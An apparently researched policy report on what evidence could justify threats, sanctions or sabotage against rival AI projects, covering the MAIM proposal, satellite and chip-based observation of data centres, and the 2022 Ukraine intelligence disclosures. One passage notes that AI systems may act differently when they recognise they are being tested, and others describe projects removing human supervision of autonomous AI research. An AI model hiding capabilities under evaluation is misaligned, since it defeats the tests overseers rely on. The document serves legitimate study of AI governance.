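# Public Evidence and Secret Intelligence as Grounds for Coercion against AI Projects

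## What is coercion against an AI project, and what evidence can be offered for it?

Coercion means using threats or harm to make another party stop or change what it is doing. States have long coerced one another over territory, trade and nuclear weapons. Since 2025 researchers and former officials have also debated coercion over artificial intelligence (AI). The target is an AI project, meaning an organised effort by a company or a state to build advanced AI, together with the chips, data centres, staff and software it uses.

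A government that believes a rival's AI project is close to producing a dangerous system may threaten the rival, cut off its supplies or damage its data centres. Allies, neutral states, courts, companies and publics then have to decide whether to support that government, tolerate what it does or resist it. Most of them cannot check independently whether the belief is right, so they depend on what the government shows them. The government can lose the people and techniques that produced the intelligence, known as sources and methods, if it shows a lot, but if it shows nothing it has to rely on trust that outsiders may not have.

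### Threats, sanctions and sabotage

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project has three main instruments short of open war. It can threaten harm. It can impose sanctions, which are economic penalties such as frozen assets, trade bans or refused export licences for chips. Or it can sabotage the project, deliberately damaging it by cyber or physical means, though sabotage can also form part of a war.

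The theory behind these instruments comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) explains his categories for military readers. Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, and compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, which includes stopping something they have already begun. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations against Egypt. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies that put the success rate of compellence at only about 35 percent.

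A government deters when it warns an AI company not to begin a particular training run (the long computation that produces a model), and compels when it demands that the company shut down a run in progress. To justify the warning, the government needs evidence of plans or preparations, but to justify the demand, it needs evidence that the run is happening.

Sabotage fits Schelling's scheme less neatly, because coercion in that scheme works through a decision by the target, who weighs the threatened pain and gives in or holds out. Schelling called action that leaves the target no decision to make "brute force". An attack that only wrecks a data centre is brute force, while one that spoils a training run and hints that the next will be spoiled too is coercion. In the debate over AI, the same act is often both, and outsiders will ask for reasons in either case, so it makes sense to treat sabotage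 together with threats and sanctions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for coercion of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed in 2025. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from making one.

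A rival may resort to coercion when it believes that an AI project poses an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as tampering that degrades a training run. Overt cyberattacks come next, then kinetic strikes (bombs or missiles) on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly critique of AI racing, notes that the proposal keeps kinetic attack as a last resort. It also argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

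The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that it can see coming. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, before any attack has taken place. The state therefore has to act on a judgement about someone else's research, rather than on evidence of an attack.

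That is why each side needs to know how far the other has got. A state might attack a harmless project if it overestimates its rival, or act too late if it underestimates it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of US officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. This is a false positive, a judgment that a dangerous project exists when it does not. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency and inspections as well as espionage to make such errors rarer, but AI progress is hard to observe by any method.

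A related argument concerns the red line, the act that will trigger the response. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a model of deterrence in which the threatening side communicates its red line clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja name one candidate, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously. But they deny that a line must be precise and announced in advance, observing that law constrains people with words as loose as "reasonable". A loose line may be enough to make a rival cautious, but the vaguer it is, the harder it is for outsiders to check whether the rival has crossed it.

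Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates MAIM as a forecast from MAIM as a recommendation, and roughly estimates how likely the forecast is, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence, about 60% that China would then mount attacks that delay US development by at least six months, and about 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives roughly 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. Even so, the estimated chance is high enough that governments might reasonably think about the justification for coercion in advance.

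### Self-defence or aggression?

The first dispute over legitimacy came soon after the proposal. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research organisation, argued that threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote the charge and answer that it "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that threatening to sabotage its project is an attempt to preserve a balance of power and can be a proportionate response.

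A threat of sabotage is coercive on Schelling's definition no matter who started the quarrel, so the self-defence reply can at most justify such threats. That justification depends on the rival actually making a bid for dominance. If the threatened data centre turns out to run only chatbots for shoppers, the justification fails.

As Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's critics doubted that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. They feared the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress.

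Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and dialogue would reduce it. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it gives little help to a neutral government that must decide whether one state's accusation against another is true.

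### Five levels of openness

The neutral government's options depend on how much the accuser reveals. In an invented case, the intelligence service of State A learns that a company in State B plans to hand the design of its next AI system to thousands of AI agents, with almost no human supervision. An engineer at the company has given the service the schedule. The service has also intercepted a message about the plan from the company's chief executive to a minister. Satellite images show a new electrical substation beside the company's largest data centre.

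State A's leaders may read the report and tell nobody outside a small circle. If they then order hackers to corrupt the company's training data, State B may suspect an attack, but no outsider can judge whether State A had good cause.

State A may instead show the schedule and the message privately to two allied intelligence services, which can ask questions and compare the documents with their own information. State A can still withhold the engineer's name, but neutral governments and the allies' own voters do not see the evidence.

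A third choice is to assert the claim in public without supporting evidence. For example, the foreign minister of State A announces, without showing any documents, that the company is weeks away from a dangerous experiment. Outsiders cannot test the claim or tell whether it rests on excellent intelligence or on a rumour.

State A may also declassify some of the supporting evidence, such as the chief executive's message with a few names blacked out and one page of the schedule. Engineers elsewhere can then say whether the plan makes technical sense, and State B can point to mistakes. Readers still have to take State A's word that the message is genuine and that the missing pages do not change its meaning.

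Finally, State A may offer evidence that anyone can check, such as the data centre's coordinates, the dates of commercial satellite images and the reference number of the substation's building permit. A newspaper in a neutral country can then buy the images, look up the permit and check these facts without having to trust State A.

The five levels are not ordered strictly by quality of proof. A bare public assertion reaches far more people than a private briefing, but the briefing gives allies much more to test. Parts of the same case can also sit at different levels. In the example, outsiders can check that the company has built a large power supply, but the more alarming claim, that it plans to remove human supervision, still rests on the engineer and the intercepted message.

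This example includes two kinds of public material that people often confuse. Open-source evidence, such as the substation images, comes from sources that anyone may lawfully use, including commercial satellite images, permits, company filings and published AI models. Declassified intelligence, such as the intercepted message once it is published, is information that a government once held secret and has chosen to publish, with or without supporting material. The two often appear together. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, commercial satellite images of Russian troops appeared alongside American and British intelligence disclosures.

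Combining the two kinds of evidence can mislead as well as inform. If State A publishes the message together with the images, a reader who confirms the substation may also believe the message, even though the images don't show who wrote it. Outsiders also can't check open-source evidence if a government cites "open sources" without naming them.

### Legitimacy and escalation

State A's coercion can be legitimate in three senses. It may be lawful, under State A's own law or international law. It may be morally justified, for instance because the danger is real and the harm proportionate. Or other states and publics may accept it as rightful, whether or not it is lawful or morally justified. Coercion can be legitimate in one sense but not another. For example, a refusal to license chip exports may be lawful but still anger allies whose companies lose business, and many people may think a cyberattack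 that prevents a catastrophe is right even if it breaks the law.

The dispute over MAIM moves between these senses. "Self-defence" is a term of both law and morality. Hendrycks and Khoja also predict that norms will change as officials grasp what superintelligence implies, and that disruption will then be easy for states to justify to their own citizens and to other governments. Even if this forecast about acceptance came true, it would not settle whether a particular attack was lawful or justified.

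Wildeford and Delaney observed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that governments in 2025 regarded AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Delaney adds that states already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their dealings with each other, so the same evidence might win acceptance for a cyberattack but not for a missile strike.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict through successive responses. Intensity rises if State A moves from hacking the data centre to bombing it. Scope widens if State B answers the hacking with sanctions on unrelated industries, or if an ally joins in. How serious a step is depends on how observers judge it. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation.

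AI sabotage could produce similar surprises with much higher stakes. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese official planning to disable an American data centre by hacking could not be certain whether the attack would count as damaging enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja see some use in escalation, because a limited early attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line when other communication has failed. This works only if the rival connects the damage with its own conduct and believes that stopping will end the attacks. State A might achieve both by publishing what it knows, and might also win over its allies. But it would also be accusing State B's leaders in front of their own public, who may not let them back down.

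## What can outsiders learn about a rival's AI project, and what can only spies learn?

A government that accuses a rival's AI project of being dangerous may be making claims about capacity, capability and intent. Capacity is what the project has, such as chips, buildings and electricity. Capability is what its AI systems can do. Intent is what its owners mean to do with those systems, and when. In the invented case of State A, the substation is evidence of capacity, while the engineer's schedule and the intercepted message are evidence of intent. Nothing in State A's file shows whether the company's AI agents are capable of designing a more dangerous system.

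### Data centres from above

Large AI data centres are easy to photograph because they cover a lot of ground and need heavy equipment for power and cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined how much ordinary satellite photographs can reveal about them. For the paper, a trained imagery analyst compared pictures of two sites with company announcements, permits and statements from the local electricity supplier.

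The site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, was still under construction. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and a free low-resolution image from the day before supported this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges, but anyone with an internet connection could see that the announcement was doubtful.

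The other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already operating. The analyst compared the sizes of its substations and inferred that the newest could supply about 150 megawatts (MW), which matched the electricity supplier's figure. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. The photographs came from a commissioned flight, which a rival state would be unlikely to allow over its territory, although satellites could take pictures there without permission.

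The research group Epoch AI does similar work on a larger scale. According to the *Methodology* for its data-centre database, the combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The researchers count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside can use, and they expect about 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. They have made larger errors, including at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Permits help to correct such mistakes and can add the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence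 interval of 30% to 79%.

Satellite photographs cannot show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, or whether AI chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Electricity use is also ambiguous, since cryptocurrency mines draw large amounts of power around the clock too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that power measurements can reveal a training run, despite most attempts to disguise it, if the observer watches for long enough. But the observer needs access to those measurements, so the method suits inspectors and spies better than journalists.

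The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an outsider who watches construction from the start may have a year or more of warning that new capacity is coming. Once a site is finished, photographs of the outside would not show whether the company had switched all of it from customer service to a dangerous experiment.

### How much could a rival hide?

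Chip records also give outsiders a rough idea of how large a data centre that nobody has photographed could be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

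The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips would be enough for five sites the size of Colossus, which has about 200,000 and is one of the largest training sites in the world. The "traced" chips have been assigned to owners only on paper, by researchers who have not seen them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures describes how they combine Nvidia's disclosures about its biggest customers with analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, so a known owner may be hosting somebody else's project.

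Customs and sales records have a similar weakness. They can show that chips entered a country, and perhaps who bought them, but not which building they ended up in. They also miss chips that never cross a border, which matter more and more in China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia there as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speeds, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

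How easily outsiders can find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The table gives their findings for facilities that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large site with heavy power and cooling equipment | High |
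| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of this size | Fairly high, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The threshold of 10,000 rests on one open study, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

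Other kinds of evidence can narrow the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power-grid analysis, spies, whistleblowers and intercepted communications, but warns that some ways of searching underground may not distinguish a data centre from other construction. Electricity records are generally less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

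Outsiders can learn more about AI projects in some countries than in others. Only three of the 86 sites in one version of Epoch AI's data are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. American local governments often publish permits online, and American companies boast about their data centres. A Chinese official who wanted to show neutral governments that an American company was expanding would have plenty of documents to cite, far more than an American official making the same complaint about a Chinese company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a public estimate and expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible one of its own.

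Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, judges that Chinese AI companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Security at American companies is lax, and the Chinese state faces fewer restrictions on surveillance at home. So secret intelligence is harder to get in China, where American officials would most need it to fill gaps in the public record.

### What published models reveal

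Public evidence about capability can be excellent when a company releases its model openly. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and repeat reported tests, without having to trust the developer or the accuser. As AI Frontiers notes, leading Chinese companies increasingly release models in this way, which partly makes up for the secrecy around their data centres.

A published model shows only the minimum its developer can do. The developer may be using a better model internally, and tests of the published model don't measure what the internal one can do. Testers can also miss some of the published model's abilities. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what an AI system can do, and that tests are less reliable when the system recognises that it is being tested.

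Outsiders also can't tell from the model itself how its developer built it, a question that American accusations against two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, raised in 2026. Developers often don't disclose even basic facts. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. An outsider who wants to connect a capable model with a particular data centre may therefore have no public evidence to use.

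Scher concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than the covert weapons programmes that states have hunted for with spies and intercepted communications. Chips and data centres are the only research inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

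A hidden team could do only so much with eight chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more computing power and becomes easier to notice. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, a small enough group for intelligence services to watch and recruit from. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer humans will know enough to blow the whistle.

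### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report in the Cipher Brief that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers. The report took their surprise as a sign that US intelligence agencies had not looked closely enough to provide a warning.

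That inference is plausible but indirect, because officials can be surprised by things their agencies had told them. The case against relying on capacity is stronger, because an analyst who ranked AI companies by their chips and data centres would have placed DeepSeek too low. Outsiders learned what R1 could do because DeepSeek chose to publish it. If the company had kept the model for internal use, the misjudgement could have lasted much longer.

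### Plans, orders and deadlines

Governments sometimes state their intentions publicly, and outsiders overlook them. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centres over five years. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that Chinese officials had given the same figure at a press event in January 2025, so it had been public for almost a year and a half.

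A company's announced plans are too general to justify urgent action. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. If a declared ambition were enough, rivals would have grounds to sabotage most of them at any time. To show that a company is about to cross a line, an accuser needs more specific evidence, such as an order to begin, a date, or a decision to remove human supervisors. That information is in private messages and in the memories of a few people, so it usually reaches a foreign government through a whistleblower, a spy or an intercept.

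Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare sources of evidence for checking compliance with a treaty. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and could start soon, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. National intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other side's cooperation, but third parties will find it harder to verify what they report. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and open-source information as less robust than either, useful only as supplements. They rank the sources by how well each would expose a violation, but a neutral government deciding whether to believe an accusation might well prefer satellite images, because it can examine them for itself.

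A spy may learn of a plan before anyone has acted on it, which gives more warning than any test of a finished model. But the information goes out of date quickly. The company might postpone the experiment the day after State A's engineer hands over the schedule. Construction takes much longer to reverse, so an old photograph of a data centre usually remains a good guide to the company's capacity.

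Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that conduct can reveal intent. They argue that if a state responds to limited sabotage by hardening its data centres and rejecting demands for transparency and negotiations, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Outsiders might be able to observe some of this conduct, but it can also have innocent explanations. A state whose data centres have just been attacked has reason to protect them, and it may refuse inspectors because it fears they will steal its technology.

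### Arnold's observability argument

Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers uses these gaps as an argument against MAIM, since deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if states know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they will:

- Computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress, which may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient use of data.
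- A breakthrough could come so quickly that a rival would not have time to recognise it and respond.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites, and an intelligence service would have to watch all of them.
- Spying can itself cause escalation, partly because an agent who is monitoring a project can also steal from it.

Arnold describes a false negative as well as the false positive over chips meant for a cloud computing service. In the false negative, American spies fail to notice a powerful new model architecture in China, and China reaches superintelligence first. Fear of a false negative makes a false positive more likely, because a government that expects to be dominated if it waits too long will be tempted to act on weaker evidence.

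*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies tend to reduce the leader's lead and increase enmity between competitors, both of which can make accidents more likely in a technological race. But it warns that secrecy, the obvious defence against spies, may make AI systems more opaque and so more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold by name. They attribute poor visibility to superintelligence races in general, and they dispute that there would be no time to respond. One critic had suggested that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that security at most AI labs is lax enough for well-resourced states to obtain their information, and that chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres could eventually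 supplement espionage.

The longer timetable helps only if rivals notice that the recursion has begun. It might start with a software change in a data centre that has been running for years, which satellites would not detect. Spies might notice it, especially if security is poor, but their evidence would be secret, and their government would still have to persuade everyone else. Inspections could produce evidence that more countries would trust, but they require the rival's consent, which a state already considering sabotage may not be able to get. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore respond reasonably to the objection that nobody would know in time, but they only partly solve the problem of proof.

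### Does public evidence match the reasons for acting?

Public evidence is strongest on capacity, at least for large data centres in open societies. But a data centre under construction rarely gives a government a reason to act within days. If construction takes more than a year, there is time to negotiate or restrict chip exports. An immediate cyberattack or missile strike needs a more urgent reason, such as a system with a dangerous new ability or an order to start a recursion. Outsiders usually know much less about such capabilities and intentions. This account of what would justify an immediate attack is partly a prediction, since it is based on proposals such as MAIM rather than on a record of past attacks on AI projects.

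The mismatch would be smaller if states based their red lines on computing capacity. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would place AI chips under monitoring, so a large secret data centre would break the rules whatever its computers were doing. A satellite photograph could then be important evidence, though someone would still have to show that the building held AI chips. But the treaty's monitoring threshold is equivalent to just 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites would miss most violations near that size.

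Openly published models are the clearest case in which outsiders can test capability for themselves. For example, if such a model could help terrorists build a weapon, laboratories in many countries could confirm it within days. But by then people all over the world would have copies, and destroying the developer's data centre would not remove them. Sanctions or sabotage might still delay the developer's next model, but the accuser would be relying on a forecast of what that model could do.

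Secret intelligence may be weak where public evidence is weak. The surprise over DeepSeek-R1 suggests that even a government with large intelligence agencies can misjudge a rival's capability, as the public does. A foreign minister who says the proof is too sensitive to publish may have obtained an engineer's schedule, or may be relying on satellite images that anyone can buy.

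## What was made public before Russia invaded Ukraine, and what did it achieve?

In late 2021 the American and British governments faced a real version of State A's choice. They had secret intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but many of their allies doubted it, and they might lose their sources if they published proof. They decided to publish some of the intelligence anyway. *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Seto, 2022) describes the volume and speed of their releases as unprecedented.

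Although this case concerned a war rather than AI, few others show as fully what happens when governments publish intelligence about an event before it happens. Commercial satellites were photographing the same Russian troops, so we can separate what outsiders could confirm from what they had to take on trust. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College Press, gives the fullest chronology. It draws heavily on press interviews with the officials who ran the disclosure campaign, so it is better evidence of what they intended than of what Russian leaders thought.

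### From troop maps to a staged video

In mid-October 2021 senior advisers told President Biden that Russia appeared to be preparing a huge offensive on several fronts. Their evidence came from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. The administration first used this evidence in private. In early November William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow and warned President Putin, over a Kremlin telephone line, of the consequences he would face if he invaded. Later that month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels. The first public map of possible invasion routes came from Ukraine's own military intelligence service (Riemer, 2022, *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*).

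The American public campaign began on 3 December, when officials deliberately leaked a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs to the *Washington Post*. They said Russia was planning to attack in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. They estimated that 100 battalion tactical groups (combat units of several hundred soldiers each) might take part, and that 50 were already in position.

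In January the releases shifted from Russian troops to alleged Russian plots. On 14 January American officials said that Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to carry out a false-flag operation, an attack on Russian speakers that Moscow would blame on Ukraine. On 20 January the United States accused Russian intelligence of recruiting Ukrainians to take over their country's government, and named four of them. On 22 January the British government described a plan to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv. It named five Ukrainians in its press release but did not include the intelligence against them. It called one of the five, the former member of parliament Yevhen Murayev, a candidate to lead the new government. On 28 January American officials told reporters that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border, which would be unusual for an exercise.

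The most disputed claim came on 3 February, when Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia was planning a fake video of Ukrainians massacring Russian speakers. It would show corpses, actors playing mourners, and Ukrainian military equipment, including Turkish-made drones like those Ukraine used. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. Price answered that he had just delivered it, and Lee replied that Price had only made "a series of allegations". Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, use the exchange to show that officials risked exposing a source if they said more and being derided if they did not.

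Both men had a point. The government had declassified the information, but Price released only a conclusion, without the evidence behind it. The British government said its own analysis agreed with the American account but did not publish that analysis either.

In February American officials began to discuss possible dates for an invasion. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could come "any day now". Two days later an unnamed official estimated that Putin would give the order on 16 February. That day passed without an attack, and Russia announced that it was withdrawing troops. American and British officials replied that the Russian force was still growing and had reached about 150,000.

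On 17 February Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, took the warning to the United Nations Security Council. He said he was there "not to start a war, but to prevent one". He argued that Russia had spent months making false claims to justify an invasion, and he acknowledged that some listeners distrusted American intelligence because of earlier errors, most notoriously over Iraq in 2003. On 23 February reports appeared that the United States had told Ukraine to expect a full-scale attack within 48 hours. The invasion began at about four the next morning.

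### Choosing and clearing the releases

Several of Biden's advisers had served under President Obama in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia. Senior intelligence officials stopped the White House from saying publicly what it knew about the soldiers. NATO could do little more than publish commercial satellite images of Russian forces near the border. In 2021 Biden ordered the intelligence chiefs to start declassifying.

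Jones describes a fairly simple procedure. A team from several departments picked out classified information that might spoil Russia's military plans or propaganda and sent it to the intelligence agencies. Experts there decided which items the team could publish or share with other governments, and refused to reveal how the agencies had obtained them. The administration also had eight guiding principles. Among other things, a release had to serve a defined policy aim, convince its intended audience and justify the risk to sources.

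Another principle was that a release should add something that open sources did not already show. This makes sense, because officials should not risk a source to repeat what a newspaper can learn from a satellite company. But it also steers releases towards subjects on which outsiders have no evidence of their own for comparison.

In late 2021 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the government's agreed assessments, judged that an invasion was "highly likely". Officials then set up a process for vetting material, which Dylan and Maguire call rigorous and attribute partly to memories of Iraq. The process was also fast; one British insider described highly classified material that was on his desk one day and public the next. In early February the government added an information unit of analysts, communications staff and behavioural scientists, which published in languages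 including Russian, German, Arabic and Mandarin.

Careful vetting can stop a government from publishing mistakes, but it does little for outsiders who cannot see how it was done. Dylan and Maguire distinguish raw intelligence, such as a recording or a photograph, from finished reports and from statements that only pass on the reports' conclusions. Apart from satellite images and confidential briefings for trusted journalists, most of the releases before the invasion were statements of this last kind. Dylan and Maguire also note that the warnings relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive images until January, while the later claims about pretexts probably drew on more sensitive intelligence. The public could therefore check less of what it heard as the crisis grew more dangerous.

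### What people outside government could see

Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, suggests thinking of independent analysts as an intelligence service of their own. They had a great deal of material, including sharp and frequent images of camps and vehicles from two satellite companies, Maxar and Planet. Bystanders with phones filmed military equipment moving west from Russia's far east. On Twitter, TikTok and Telegram, people of varying reliability reported queues for petrol and heavier shelling in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine.

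The final warning came from traffic data on Google Maps. In the early hours of 24 February, Jeffrey Lewis and other researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California saw a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the Ukrainian border. They concluded that the troops were moving, before Putin had announced the attack. This gave only hours of notice, whereas the secret intelligence had given months.

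Some of the visible preparations were hard to explain as a bluff. Dylan and Maguire point to the scale on which Russia assembled field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition. But the images did not settle what Putin intended. In November 2021 an unnamed European diplomat who had seen plenty of evidence of the build-up still saw no sign that Putin intended to attack. Harrington concludes that open sources revealed much about Russia's capabilities but very little about its intentions, and that the official releases mattered most because they filled this gap.

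Jones argues that independent analysts made the American government more credible by confirming parts of its account. That is true, but partial confirmation carries the risk described earlier with State A's substation. A reader who had checked the troop numbers might also have believed the story about the video, even though the troops were no evidence for it. Outsiders were better able to test Russia's claims. When Russian propagandists circulated forged evidence of Ukrainian attacks in February, open-source analysts quickly exposed it, and Dylan and Maguire say the analysts needed little help from governments.

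The table follows Seto's timeline for most of the claims and adds how each one turned out.

| Date | Claim | What officials showed | Who could check it | Did it prove right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Russia was planning to attack on several fronts in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | A document, a map and satellite photographs | Anyone with commercial images could check the build-up, but not the plan | Yes, though the reported build-up was nearer 150,000 in mid-February |
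| 14 January | Russian operatives were in place to stage an attack and blame Ukraine | Nothing beyond the statement | No outsider | Unsettled, though Russia did later blame Ukraine for incidents such as a car bombing |
| 20 and 22 January | Russia was preparing a pro-Russian government | Names of four Ukrainians (United States) and five (Britain) | Reporters could question the people named, but could not see the intelligence | Unsettled, because Russia failed to take Kyiv |
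| 28 January | Russia was moving blood supplies to the border | Nothing beyond officials' word | Outsiders could look for field hospitals, but not for blood | It fits the invasion that followed |
| 3 February | Russia was planning a fake massacre video | A spoken description | No outsider | Unsettled, because no such video appeared |
| 13 February | The attack could come before 20 February, perhaps on the 16th | Nothing beyond the statement | Everyone, by waiting | Wrong by several days |
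| 16 and 17 February | Russia was adding troops, not withdrawing them | Statements by American, British and NATO officials | Anyone with recent commercial images, at least in part | Yes |

The invasion proved the main warning right, which has tended to make the other claims seem more credible. But three of the seven claims, all about covert plots, remain unsettled. Harrington saw at the time that if the video never appeared, outsiders would be unable to tell whether the intelligence had been wrong or Russia had dropped the plan because the United States had exposed it.

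### Deterrence and timing

The disclosures did not deter Russia from invading, but it is less clear whether they were supposed to. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, told Parliament in January that declassifying the intelligence was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence", and Price said that the Americans wanted to dissuade Russia. Dylan and Maguire take such statements seriously. They think deterrence was the most ambitious aim, and that officials may have turned in the last weeks before the invasion to winning the argument over who was to blame.

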